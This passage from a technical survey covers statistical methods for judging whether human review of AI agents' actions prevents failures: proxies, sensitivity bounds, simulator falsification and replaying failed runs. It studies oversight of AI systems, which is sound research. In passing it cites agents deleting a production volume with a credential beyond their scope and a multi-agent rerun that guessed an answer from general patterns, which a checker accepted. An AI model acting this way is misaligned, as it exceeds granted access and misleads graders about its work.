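The best older method, weighted importance sampling, averaged 0.48, and some of its successes came from numerical ties. The simulator's correlations are all positive, but with only five versions, most of the intervals include very weak correlations. The versions also differed far more than two oversight designs usually would. An agent that takes a quarter of its actions at random is easy to tell from one that takes none, whereas the gates compared on the invented worked log had failure rates of 2.80% and 1.96%.

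Liu and colleagues give no bound on how errors build up from one simulated step to the next, and they don't test how log size affects the results.

The simulator has a more basic difficulty with rare disasters, because it learns consequences from logged runs and is designed to keep simulated runs close to them. If no logged run deleted a production volume with a token meant for domains, the simulator has no data showing that such a deletion is possible. To evaluate human review, a company would also have to simulate the reviewers' answers.

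### When reviewers knew more than the log

To correct the bias in a confounded log, the analyst needs a *proxy* for the hidden facts that reviewers used, which is a recorded item that varies with those facts without measuring them exactly. One proxy is generally not enough, because the analyst doesn't know how often it is wrong, but two can be enough if their errors are independent of each other.

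Tennenholtz and colleagues applied this idea to POMDPs in 2019 and believed their result was the first of its kind. They use the observation just before a decision and the observation at the decision as two views of the hidden state. For each action a, they form a matrix of the probabilities P(z_i | a, z_{i−1}) of each current observation given the previous one. This matrix must be invertible so that the method can correct for observations being imperfect measures of the state. With two hidden states and yes-or-no observations, this means the probability of a positive observation must depend on whether the previous one was positive.

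The condition fails if the hidden state is drawn independently at each step, because the previous observation then carries no information about the current state. Even when the condition holds, Tennenholtz and colleagues warn that estimating the inverses of large matrices can produce large errors or require very large samples. They also describe a version that separates the recorded and hidden parts of the state and lets past decisions depend on both. This is closer to the situation of a human reviewer, who uses both the screen and memory.

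The original theorem requires as many hidden states as there are possible observations, which is unrealistic when observations are rich. *A Spectral Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation for POMDPs* (Nair and Jiang, 2021) relaxes this requirement to allow more observations than states. It requires only that the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, equal the number of hidden states. It also uses the entire earlier history as one of the proxies, which can satisfy the rank condition when a single earlier observation doesn't.

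In *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021) replaced the matrices with *bridge functions*, which an analyst can fit with neural networks when observations are too varied to list. Like g above, a bridge function turns an observable proxy into a quantity with the right average in every hidden state, but it does so for confounded logs. In a small simulation with 10,000 runs of 100 steps, where past actions matched the hidden state 75% of the time, the true value of the target policy was 4.94. The bridge estimate was 5.01, while a naive method that treated the observation as the state gave 7.0. When past actions matched the hidden state only 25% of the time, the true value was 5.03, the bridge estimate was 5.07 and the naive estimate was 3.0.

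### One step worked through

The worked log has no proxies, so this example uses separate invented counts. Of 10,000 runs, half are easy and half are hard, but the log doesn't record which. Reviewers stepped in on 20% of easy runs and 80% of hard ones. Reviewed runs fail 2% of the time if they are easy and 12% if they are hard, so reviewing everything would give a failure rate of 7%. The log contains 5,000 reviewed runs, of which 1,000 were easy and 4,000 hard. Of these 5,000 runs, 500 failed, so the naive estimate of the failure rate under full review is 10%.

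Suppose the log also contains two yes-or-no items, Z and W. Each is positive in 20% of easy runs and 80% of hard runs, and among runs of the same difficulty, the two are independent. Among the reviewed runs, the analyst would see the following.

| Reviewed runs | Number | Failures | W positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z positive | 3,400 | 388 (11.41%) | 2,600 (76.47%) |
| Z negative | 1,600 | 112 (7.00%) | 800 (50.00%) |

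The analyst looks for a bridge function h(W) = h₀ + h₁W, with W equal to 1 if positive and 0 if negative, whose average matches the failure rate in both rows:

h₀ + 0.7647 h₁ = 0.1141
h₀ + 0.5000 h₁ = 0.0700

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h₁ = 0.0441 / 0.2647 = 0.1667, and then h₀ = −0.0133, so

h(W) = −0.0133 + 0.1667 W.

W is positive in half of the 10,000 runs, so the average of h over the whole log is −0.0133 + 0.5 × 0.1667 = 0.07, which is the true rate.

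This works because the two rows contain different mixtures of easy and hard runs. A function of W that matches the failure rate in both mixtures must average 2% over easy runs and 12% over hard ones. This function, h, is the same as g in the example with warnings, but here the analyst found it without knowing any rate for easy or hard runs. Only the averages of h can be read as failure rates, so an individual value can be negative, such as −1.33%.

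Treating the proxies as ordinary recorded facts would not have been enough. Comparing runs with the same W and averaging over all runs gives 9.2%, and comparing runs with the same values of both proxies gives 8.6%. To find the effect of review, the analyst would repeat the calculation on the unreviewed runs and subtract one result from the other.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. With these counts, the corrected estimate of 7% has a 95% interval of about ±1.3 percentage points, compared with ±0.8 for the naive estimate. Weak proxies reduce precision much more. If each were positive in 45% of easy runs and 55% of hard ones, the analyst would have to divide by a difference in W between the two rows of only 0.6 percentage points. That difference would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the analyst couldn't tell from the data whether it was positive or negative.

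### Which logged items could serve as proxies

*Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) gives the conditions for a valid pair. Among runs with the same hidden factor and recorded facts, W and Z must be independent, W must be unrelated to the decision to review, and Z must be unrelated to failure once that decision is fixed. Both must also carry enough information about the hidden factor (*completeness*).

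Z may influence the decision to review, and W may influence the outcome. For agents, Z could therefore come from what only the reviewers read, and W from what only the agent read. An on-call engineer's note about a customer's fragile setup could serve as Z if the agent never had access to it. Error messages that the agent received before the checkpoint could serve as W if the approval prompt didn't show them. The wording of the original request would make a poor Z because the agent acts on that wording, which can directly cause a failure.

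A monitor's score could serve as W if the monitor ran silently, but not if reviewers saw the score and reacted to it. In the simplified PocketOS example, the file containing the credential would be useless as a proxy because it looked the same whether or not the credential reached production.

Chen and colleagues use language models to extract proxies from text, and describe several ways this goes wrong. Text written after the decision is unsafe to use, because the decision or its result may have shaped it. An agent's apology after a deletion would be an example. Taking both proxies from the same text is also a mistake, since any oddity in the text affects both. They use two separate texts, such as a nurse's notes and a heart scan report on the same patient, and have a different language model read each.

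In the invented example, drawing W and Z from the same text can restore more than half of the original bias. Suppose W repeats Z in a random half of runs because both come from the same passage of the transcript. W is still positive in 20% of easy runs and 80% of hard ones, so it looks as good as before, but the bridge calculation now gives 8.7% instead of 7%.

### Noticing that the proxies are bad

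With two yes-or-no proxies, the calculation has two equations and two unknowns, so it gives an answer for almost any pair of items, even if they are invalid proxies, and leaves no spare data to check it. It also gives an answer when the hidden factor has three levels, which two-valued proxies generally can't distinguish. The analyst can't test the independence conditions directly because they involve a factor that nobody recorded. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) describes the usual alternative, judging them from knowledge of the field, as potentially "subjective and unreliable".

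Chen and colleagues propose a check based on the odds ratio between the two proxies, which measures how strongly they are associated. In the example it is 4.5. A ratio close to 1 would mean that the proxies are nearly unrelated, so at least one of them is only weakly related to the hidden factor. When W repeats Z in half of the runs, the ratio rises to about 28, which suggests that the proxies share more than the hidden factor, unless both are very accurate. In tests on synthetic data and on real clinical notes with simulated outcomes, estimates that passed the check had little bias, and those that failed it were often biased.

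Adding proxies doesn't guarantee enough information. *ProximalFM* (2026) examined artificial datasets that all had at least as many proxy variables as hidden ones. Averaged over the hidden variables, a proxy typically explained about 28% of the variation, but it typically explained only 5% for the variable it captured worst. In about 60% of the datasets, this worst figure was below 10%, the paper's threshold for a weak proxy. The worst figure is the relevant one because the correction needs information about every hidden variable that matters.

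A company with three candidate proxies can calculate the failure rate with different pairs and compare the results. A clear disagreement means that at least one pair is invalid. Agreement is less informative, because proxies from the same transcript may share the same flaw. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) derives the conditions under which an analyst can still find the effect when some proxies are invalid and nobody knows which.

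Most recent work concerns efficiency and longer sequences of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Bennett and Kallus with a doubly robust version for sequences, and describes a clinical test that used earlier observations as Z and current ones as W. The proxy method ranked treatment policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases where naive methods failed. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kuang and others showing that, for policies without memory, the error bounds grow only polynomially with the number of steps. *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2026) uses the log more efficiently by rotating which part is used for each stage of fitting. These advances make the estimate more precise only when the proxies are valid.

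A company that can randomise some of its reviews has a better test. It can compare the failure rate under review calculated from the randomly chosen runs with the rate calculated from the other runs using the proxies. In the example, the random reviews would give about 7%, so a proxy estimate of 8.7% would look suspicious. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 3,000 random reviews, even if the proxy estimate had no sampling error.

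## Bounding the answer when the reasons for past reviews are unknown

Without valid proxies or random reviews, an analyst cannot use a log to estimate a single figure for the effect of review, but can estimate a range. The width of that range depends on how much the analyst assumes about the unrecorded reasons for past reviews.

### Bounds that assume nothing

In 1990 the economist Charles Manski showed how to bound an effect using only the lowest and highest values an outcome can take. In the invented example log, 56 of the 800 reviewed high-risk runs failed, as did 128 of the 800 unreviewed ones.

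To find the failure rate with every run reviewed, the analyst would have to know how the 800 unreviewed runs would have ended with a review. At best none of them would have failed, and at worst all of them would have, so the rate lies between

56/1,600 = 3.5% and (56 + 800)/1,600 = 53.5%.

Nobody knows how the 800 reviewed runs would have ended without a review either, so the failure rate with no reviews lies between

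128/1,600 = 8% and (128 + 800)/1,600 = 58%.

The reduction from review is therefore somewhere between 8 − 53.5 = −45.5 percentage points and 58 − 3.5 = +54.5 points.

When the reasons for past reviews are unknown, any log of successes and failures gives a range for the effect of review that is 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. The width of this range is the sum of two uncertainties. The share of cases that weren't reviewed sets the uncertainty in the failure rate if every case were reviewed, and the share that were reviewed sets the uncertainty in the failure rate if none were. The two shares always add up to 100%, so a larger log doesn't narrow the range. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) separates statistical uncertainty, which comes from limited data and imperfect models, from uncertainty about causes, which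 can remain even with infinite data.

The failure rate under one rule can have a much narrower range. If reviewers had seen 95% of all production deletions, the log would narrow the failure rate with review to a range five percentage points wide, whatever their reasons for skipping the rest. But it would contain very little information about how deletions turn out without review.

### Capping the influence of hidden reasons

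To narrow the range for the effect, the analyst has to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden reasons influenced which runs were reviewed. The two usual limits both use the odds of review. Let o(x, u) be these odds, the probability of review divided by the probability of no review, for a run with recorded facts x and hidden factor u.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's model compares two runs that look the same in the log but have different hidden factors, u and u′. It assumes that

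o(x, u) / o(x, u′) ≤ Γ.

Zhiqiang Tan's *marginal sensitivity model* (2006) compares each run with the average for runs that look like it. If o(x) is the odds of review among all runs with recorded facts x, the model assumes that

1/Λ ≤ o(x, u) / o(x) ≤ Λ.

In either model, a value of 1 means hidden factors had no influence on the choice to review. Suppose reviewers stepped in on half of the high-risk runs, so the average odds of review were 1. With Λ = 2, the odds for any one run were between 1/2 and 2, so its chance of review was between 33% and 67%. The odds at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 4, so Γ would have to be 4 to allow both. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) notes that Rosenbaum's parameter grows roughly as the square of Tan's. Some papers write Γ for both, so a reader has to check which model a reported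 value belongs to.

### The high-risk runs at Λ = 2

Importance weighting gave each high-risk run an estimated weight w̃ of 2. Under Tan's model the true weight w can differ from w̃, but only within the limits

1 + (w̃ − 1)/Λ ≤ w ≤ 1 + Λ(w̃ − 1).

With w̃ = 2 and Λ = 2, the true weight lies between 1.5 and 3. The 56 failures among reviewed runs then represent between 56 × 1.5 = 84 and 56 × 3 = 168 failures in 1,600 runs, or 5.25% to 10.5%. The 128 failures among unreviewed runs represent between 192 and 384, or 12% to 24%.

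At Λ = 2, the highest possible failure rate with review (10.5%) is below the lowest possible rate without it (12%), so review still helps. The reduction is between 12 − 10.5 = 1.5 points and 24 − 5.25 = 18.75 points. Reviewing all 1,600 runs would therefore prevent between 24 and 300 failures, compared with the earlier estimate of 144.

| Λ | Chance of review for any one run | Failure rate with review | Failure rate without review | Reduction in points |
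|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 9.0 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 5.8% to 8.8% | 13.3% to 20.0% | 4.6 to 14.2 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 5.3% to 10.5% | 12.0% to 24.0% | 1.5 to 18.8 |
| 16/7 | 30% to 70% | 5.0% to 11.5% | 11.5% to 26.3% | 0 to 21.3 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 4.7% to 14.0% | 10.7% to 32.0% | −3.3 to 27.3 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 3.5% to 53.5% | 8.0% to 58.0% | −45.5 to 54.5 |

To find where the conclusion fails, set the highest rate with review equal to the lowest rate without it:

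3.5% × (1 + Λ) = 8% × (1 + 1/Λ).

The right-hand side equals 8% × (1 + Λ)/Λ, so the factor 1 + Λ cancels and Λ = 8/3.5 = 16/7, or about 2.29. This is also the ratio of the two failure rates in the log, 16% to 7%. As long as failures are fairly rare, Λ equals that ratio whatever share of runs got a review.

At that value, the log is compatible with reviews having no effect. In this scenario, 184 of the 1,600 runs fail whether or not anyone reviews them, and the other 1,416 succeed either way. Reviewers looked at 56 of the 184 (30%) and 744 of the 1,416 (53%), so they were more likely to review runs that would succeed anyway. The odds of review in the two groups differ by a factor of about 2.5, which is Rosenbaum's Γ for this scenario.

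### Adding sampling error

The ranges so far treat the counts as exact, but another 1,600 runs would give slightly different counts. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) accounts for this uncertainty by resampling. The analyst builds a new log of the same size by drawing runs at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculates both ends of the range. After doing this many times, the analyst forms an interval from a low percentile of the lower ends to a high percentile of the upper ends.

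For the high-risk runs at Λ = 2, a 95% interval for the reduction is about −2 to +23 points. It includes zero, so if hidden reasons were that strong, the log doesn't show that review helps. With sampling error included, the conclusion that review helps holds only up to a Λ of about 1.7.

The low-risk runs show why this step is needed. Under the ratio rule, the low-risk result holds until Λ = 2, which makes it look nearly as robust as the high-risk result. But sampling error alone can explain the low-risk difference even at Λ = 1.

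### Sharp and efficient bounds

A bound is *sharp* if the data and the assumptions allow no narrower one. Many older methods are not sharp because they don't require the weights of the reviewed runs to add up to the total number of runs. Here, the 800 reviewed runs stand in for all 1,600, so their weights must add up to 1,600. In the worst case at Λ = 2, the 56 failures each have a weight of 3 and account for 168 runs. The 744 successes must then account for the other 1,432, at about 1.92 each.

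A looser calculation gives every success the minimum weight of 1.5 and divides by the resulting total, which is only 1,284. This raises the highest failure rate with review from 10.5% to 13.1% and reduces the lowest rate without review from 12% to 8.7%. The conclusion then fails at Λ = 1.59 instead of 2.29, so an analyst using this method would discard a finding that the same log and assumption support.

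Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, argue that an influential method by Kallus and Zhou produces a loose bound and therefore overly cautious policies. Their method uses a sharp bound and a doubly robust estimator, so the analyst can use flexible machine learning models to predict outcomes and past decisions. In data on the American preschool programme Head Start, a standard method that ignores hidden factors recommended enrolling no children, while their method gave priority to children with lower family incomes and less educated mothers.

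*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the sharp bound and an *efficient* estimator of it, which has the lowest possible variance among unbiased estimators. In the worst case, the runs with the worst outcomes get the largest weight. Because the weights must add up to a fixed total, at most 1/(1 + Λ) of runs can have that weight, which is one in three at Λ = 2.

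They tested the sharp method by using it to choose treatments in simulated data, and measured the gain over choosing at random. When hidden confounding was weak (Λ = 2), a standard doubly robust method gained 1.30 and the sharp method gained 1.12, so the extra caution reduced the gain. At Λ = 8, the standard method gained 0.07, Kallus and Zhou's method gained 0.22, and the sharp method gained 0.66. The sharp method still beat the standard one when the assumed Λ was far from the true value of 7.

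Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, trained a neural network on synthetic datasets to predict the bounds for a new dataset at any strength of confounding. The network is orders of magnitude faster than solving each case separately, so an analyst could plot the bounds across a range of confounding strengths instead of checking one or two.

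### Why small influences add up over a run

Namkoong and colleagues extend Rosenbaum's model to sequences of decisions. They assume that at each step t, given the same recorded history, the odds of choosing any one available action over another differ by at most a factor of Γ_t between any two values of the hidden factor.

Even a small Γ_t can badly distort the estimate if it applies at every step. In an example adapted from their paper to agents, half of all runs are easy and always succeed, and half are hard and always fail, whether or not reviewers step in. At each of ten checkpoints, reviewers step in on 54.5% of easy runs and 45.5% of hard ones. The odds of stepping in are therefore 1.2 for easy runs and 1/1.2 for hard ones, and their ratio, Γ_t, is 1.44.

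Among runs reviewed at all ten checkpoints, easy runs outnumber hard ones by 1.2¹⁰ to 1, or 6.2 to 1, so only 14% fail. Among runs that were never reviewed, 86% fail. Importance weighting would give these same two figures however large the log, and the analyst would conclude that a useless review prevents most failures. With the same reviewers and only one checkpoint, 45.5% of reviewed runs and 54.5% of unreviewed runs would have failed.

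Namkoong and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation is almost always unreliable when hidden factors affect every decision. They propose a narrower model in which a hidden factor affects only one decision, at a known step. A company's logs might fit this model if an engineer decides on a hunch whether to supervise a run closely, and a fixed program makes every later decision from logged data.

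The simplest lower bound in this model divides every positive outcome by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. This is far too cautious, because if every logged run scored 1, the bound at Γ = 2 would be only 0.5. The paper's better bound also requires the adjustment factors to average 1, which would give the correct value of 1 in that case. To compute it, the analyst fits a prediction model that penalises outcomes below the prediction Γ times as heavily as those above it, which pulls the prediction towards the bad outcomes.

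The team used both bounds to assess whether giving antibiotics at the start helps simulated sepsis patients, who received up to five rounds of treatment and scored +1 for discharge and −1 for death. Doctors' first decision depended partly on a hidden factor linked to recovery, with a true Γ of 5. The better bound supported the correct conclusion, that antibiotics help, for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, which includes the true value. The simple bound was inconclusive beyond 1.75.

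Their second simulation compared two ways of helping children with autism who speak very little. One policy used a speech device throughout. The other began with a therapist and added the device at week 12 for children who responded slowly. The simulated clinicians based their choices at week 12 partly on unrecorded impressions, and the true Γ was 2.

In one version the second policy was worse, but the standard estimate ranked it higher. The lower bound at Γ = 2 showed that hidden confounding could explain its apparent advantage. In another version the second policy was better, and the bound confirmed this up to Γ = 4.2. When the data had no hidden confounding, the better bound supported the second policy up to Γ = 2.78, and the simple bound supported it up to Γ = 1.32.

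These are favourable cases, because the step with the hidden factor is known and the runs are short. For runs longer than about ten steps, the team found too few logged runs that matched the new policy. The team also left open the case of two to five affected decisions, which its calculation method cannot handle.

### Hidden factors that last and hidden factors that pass

Bruns-Smith shows that the duration of a hidden factor matters as much as its strength. A *fresh* factor takes an independent value at each step, like a brief service outage that an engineer notices on another screen. A *persistent* factor keeps the same value, like the permissions of the token in the PocketOS run.

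If all hidden factors are fresh at each step, the recorded situation still contains everything that carries over to the next step. The analyst can then fit a model of how situations follow one another and work backwards from the last step, using at each step the worst transition probabilities that the log and the assumptions allow. This kind of problem is called a *robust Markov decision process*.

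Bruns-Smith adds a second parameter, Δ, which caps how far the hidden factor can shift the odds of each next situation. If an engineer knows that the software behaves almost the same whatever the hidden factor is, the analyst can set a small Δ, which narrows the range even when Λ is large.

Bruns-Smith compared this method with that of Namkoong and colleagues on four small test environments that had a hidden factor at the first step only. Each method received the true value of its own parameters. The table gives the new policy's estimated value, the two lower bounds on it, and the old policy's value for comparison. Higher numbers are better.

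| Environment | Old policy | New policy, ignoring hidden factors | Lower bound, Namkoong and colleagues | Lower bound, Bruns-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Graph | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Discrete MC | −18.19 | −15.69 | −64.50 | −15.96 |
| Gridworld | −0.50 | −0.36 | −2.39 | −0.41 |

Bruns-Smith's bound is above the old policy's value in three environments, and the other bound is above it in one. Much of the gap comes from assuming that the hidden factors are fresh at each step, which Bruns-Smith considers unreasonable for most medical data. The assumption is also doubtful for agents, because some factors stay the same for a whole run, such as what a credential gives access to, how fragile a customer's setup is and how unclear the original request was.

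Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, assume a limit on how long a hidden factor lasts but not on its strength. They calculate Manski-style bounds at each step, combine them backwards from the last step, and prove that the result is sharp.

Suppose a gate reviewed half of the runs at each of three checkpoints. Only one run in eight got all three reviews, so with no assumptions, the failure rate under full review can only be narrowed to a range 87.5 percentage points wide. If hidden factors never carry over from one checkpoint to the next, and all runs reach the last checkpoint in the same recorded situation, the range shrinks to 50 points. But if the agent can do irreversible damage at any checkpoint, the range is about as wide as it was with no assumptions. Alvarez and Ferrando treat the probabilities in the log as known exactly, so a real analysis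 would also have to account for sampling error.

### Deciding when to defer to people who know more

A hidden factor that biases the log can also be a reason to involve a human, who may have information the software lacks. Gao and Yin (2023) build on this idea in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*. Their system has a router, which uses the recorded facts to assign each case to a human or an algorithm, and a rule by which the algorithm chooses an action. They train both together to minimise the total cost, including the cost of the human's time, under the worst weights that Tan's model allows.

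Their small example shows how this changes the decision. In half of all cases, action 1 saves 2 units and action 0 saves nothing. In the other half, action 0 saves 1 unit and action 1 saves nothing. The type of case is hidden, but humans can partly tell the types apart and choose the better action 80% of the time, which saves 1.2 units on average. An algorithm that always chose action 1 would save 1 unit on average.

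In the log, though, 80% of the cases with action 1 are of the first type, because the humans chose it mostly for those. Action 1 therefore appears to save 1.6 units, and an analyst who ignored hidden factors would replace the humans. The humans' choices correspond to Λ = 4. At that value, the algorithm saves 1 unit in the worst case, which is less than 1.2, so the router keeps the cases with the humans.

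Gao and Yin tested the system on four kinds of data:

- synthetic cases with three simulated decision-makers
- 10,459 applications for home equity loans, with simulated loan officers, one of whom used much more outside information than the other two
- about 7,300 patients from the International Stroke Trial, with simulated doctors and outcomes predicted by a model
- sentences that five real annotators had labelled as scientific or not, from which the researchers removed some cases to create confounding

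In the synthetic cases, the system did better than humans alone when the assumed Λ was close to the true value, while a robust algorithm without human help almost never did. On the loan and stroke data, the system performed best when Λ was correct, and a version that sent each case to the most suitable person did better still. Setting Λ too high reduced the gains but did not eliminate them. A deferral system that ignored hidden factors improved on the baseline for loans but not consistently for stroke patients. On the annotators' data, where the true confounding need not match the worst case, the robust system still performed best over a wide range of Λ.

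An agent log is harder to use than these datasets. In Gao and Yin's setting, humans made every past decision, so the average result of human decisions can be computed directly from the data, and only the algorithm's result needs a bound. In the worked log, reviewers saw half of the high-risk runs, so the results with and without review both need bounds. The humans in Gao and Yin's model also choose the action themselves, while a reviewer usually approves or refuses an action the agent proposed.

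### Choosing a value for Λ

Analysts usually start by comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones. They estimate the odds of review from all the recorded facts, then estimate them again without one fact and measure the change. Jin and colleagues do this for each fact in turn. Gao and Yin suggest also leaving out groups of related facts, since a hidden factor may resemble a group more than a single fact.

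Suppose that reviewers stepped in on 60% of the high-risk runs that touched production and 40% of the others, with equal numbers of each. The odds of a reviewer stepping in are then 1.5 and 0.67, compared with 1 for the whole group, so leaving out production access corresponds to Λ = 1.5. A hidden factor as influential as production access wouldn't overturn the high-risk result. Two independent factors of that size would together reach 1.5² = 2.25, which is just below the failure point of 2.29 but well above the failure point of 1.7 that allows for sampling error.

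The choice of comparison matters a lot. In the whole worked log, the odds of review are 1,000 to 9,000, or 0.11, but among high-risk runs they are 1. Leaving out the risk label therefore corresponds to Λ = 9. Few hidden factors would influence reviews as much as the label the gate uses, but a reviewer who knows that a system is about to fail might well give that knowledge more weight than anything on the screen.

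Random reviews provide a better reference for choosing Λ. Jin and colleagues studied a job-training programme that had chosen at random who was eligible, and used the randomisation to calculate a separate lower bound on the programme's effect. They then took the smallest Λ at which the lower bound from their own method no longer exceeded the separate one. A company can do something similar with randomly chosen reviews. If 9% of randomly reviewed high-risk runs failed, compared with 7% of those that reviewers had picked, then 3.5% × (1 + Λ) must be at least 9%, so Λ is at least 1.57.

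A *negative control* is an outcome that review cannot have affected, such as an error the agent made before the checkpoint. Any difference in this outcome between reviewed and unreviewed runs must come from chance or from how reviewers chose which runs to review. Suppose 10% of the reviewed high-risk runs contained an earlier error, compared with 15% of the unreviewed ones. Since review had no effect on these errors, Λ must be at least 15/10 = 1.5 by the ratio rule. The analyst can then adjust for earlier errors, but other differences of that size may remain.

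Whatever value of Λ the analyst prefers, the report should include the value at which the conclusion changes. Namkoong and colleagues call this the *design sensitivity* and recommend asking the people who made the decisions which values are plausible. For the high-risk runs, the analyst would report that the benefit of review disappears at Λ = 2.29, or at about 1.7 after allowing for sampling error, and that production access corresponds to Λ = 1.5.

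### Is Λ just a guess?

Nobody can measure Λ from the log alone, so an analyst who wants a favourable answer could pick a small value. But analysts who ignore hidden factors are in effect choosing 1, the most optimistic value, usually without mentioning it. The value at which the verdict flips can be calculated from the counts. Engineers can then use their knowledge of how reviews work to judge whether reviewers could have looked at only 30% of the runs that were bound to fail and 53% of the rest.

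A more serious problem is that Λ limits the hidden factor's influence on every run. Suppose one engineer always reviews a run when the agent picks up a certain token, and this happens in 1% of runs. The odds of review for those runs are infinite, so no value of Λ is large enough, even though they can change the overall failure rate by at most one percentage point. Javurek and colleagues also cover *f-sensitivity models*, which limit the hidden factor's influence on average and so allow a few extreme cases.

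Sometimes the analyst knows the direction of the hidden influence and doesn't need to estimate its size. If reviewers tended to step in on runs that were more likely to fail with or without a review, the logged difference of nine points understates the benefit of review. The worst cases in the table all assume that reviewers instead favoured runs that would turn out well. An organisation whose engineers respond mainly to alarms can reasonably doubt that assumption.

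### Proving a simulator wrong

Bounds computed without assumptions are too wide to show whether review works, but they can show that a simulator is inaccurate. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) study simulators that predict how a real process would respond to a sequence of actions. They call a simulator correct if it gives the right distribution of results for every possible sequence.

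Without further assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounders, deployment logs can't establish whether human oversight would have prevented a failure, because two different processes can produce the same log yet respond differently to actions people did not take.

The data can still contradict a simulator. For each sequence of actions, the analyst keeps the outcomes of the logged runs that followed it and computes the average over all runs twice, giving the other runs first the lowest possible outcome and then the highest. A correct simulator's average for that sequence must lie between these two averages. If it lies outside them by more than sampling error can explain, the simulator is wrong, whatever hidden reasons people had for their decisions. Cornish and colleagues derived bounds for sequences that can be much narrower than Manski's original ones, and used an inequality that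 controls the rate of false alarms in samples of any size. They applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body, using intensive-care records of sepsis patients.

Suppose a company's simulator predicts that only 2% of high-risk runs would fail if humans reviewed all of them. In the worked log, 56 reviewed runs failed, which is 3.5% of the 1,600 runs. Even allowing for sampling error, the rate can't be as low as 2%, so the prediction is wrong. But a prediction of 5% or 40% would pass this check, so passing is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate.

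The test also loses power as runs get longer. If a gate reviewed half the runs at each of three checkpoints, and 4% of the fully reviewed runs failed, the test would reject only predicted failure rates below 0.5% or above 88%. A company can find more of the simulator's errors by checking its predictions after a single decision, and by starting with the kinds of action that reviewers nearly always saw, because the bounds on the failure rate with review are narrow for those actions.

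## Replaying failed runs from a restored state

Replaying a failed run from an earlier state, with an overseer's action in place of the agent's, produces a second outcome to compare with the original. This can narrow the range of answers that the log alone leaves open about whether oversight would have prevented the failure. Hidden facts, such as what a credential gives access to, are the same in both runs, so they can't confound the comparison.

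### The procedure

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this idea into a test with a control. To try out an intervention at step t of a failed run, they

1. start from the initial state and repeat the agent's recorded actions up to step t − 1
2. check that every action produces exactly the same observation as in the log
3. carry out the overseer's action a′ instead of the agent's action a, and show the agent the result
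4. let the same agent continue alone to the end, k times from the same state, because its later choices are partly random
5. repeat steps 3 and 4 with the agent's own action a.

The score, which they call *causal repair*, is

(successes after a′) / k − (successes after a) / k.

They use k = 5. The subtracted term is a *placebo*, which goes through the same restoration and restart without the overseer's correction.

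The agent has to continue live in step 4 because the rest of the old log records a different run. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested the effect of using old logs instead. The experiment restored coding runs partway through and continued them with a different language model. When the switch came early, the new model's first action differed from the logged one about three times in four. Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the new model's own earlier run on the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real result was a success.

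### Why the agent's own action needs a replay too

As a placebo, Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's original action at a randomly chosen step in failed runs, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any help from the overseer. A random step often comes before the agent has overlooked the crucial fact, so the restarted agent probably gets a second chance to find it. Without the placebo, an analyst would credit the overseer with these recoveries.

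Complete reruns are no more stable. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, studied 536 failures of systems in which several language-model agents work together on web tasks. Restarting each task up to three times, with no advice, fixed 6.9% of the failures. The team also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of these had at least one failed rerun. A new success may not mean that the agent avoided its mistake. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but they never found the weather records. In a rerun, they answered 30% and admitted relying on general historical patterns, and the automatic checker accepted the answer.

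A low placebo rate also narrows the range of recovery rates consistent with the average failure rates. Suppose 55% of continuations succeed with the overseer's action and 28% with the agent's own. The overseer then rescues between 38% and 76% of the continuations that would otherwise fail, depending on how many successes the intervention turns into failures. If only 3.5% succeed with the agent's own action, the intervention has few successes to turn into failures, so the range shrinks to between 53% and 57%.

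### A simulated back office

Canale and Soulis built a simulated online retailer called OpsWorld, with customers, orders, support tickets, internal documents and stock in three warehouses. An agent has to pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls or record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy filed beside the current one, a second customer with the same name, or a product code that appears only in a photographed QR code. A program compares the final records with the correct result, down to the cent for refunds, so no person or model has to judge success.

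Four small language models made nearly all of the 792 first attempts at these tasks, and 124 attempts ended in a clear failure. The agents retried each failed task twice, and in 78 cases the agent failed at least two of its three attempts. Canale and Soulis then replayed the agent's own action five times at the first irreversible step, and dropped any failure in which more than one replay succeeded. That left 62 failures, with an average spontaneous success rate of 3.5% at that step.

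The results therefore describe mistakes that an agent makes repeatedly. Half of the original 124 failures did not qualify. A more capable agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced only three repeated failures in 210 first attempts, and replays of those three succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, so none qualified. A company with a capable agent may find many failures like these in its log. If a reviewer had stepped in, the run would often have succeeded, but so would the agent's next attempt without the reviewer.

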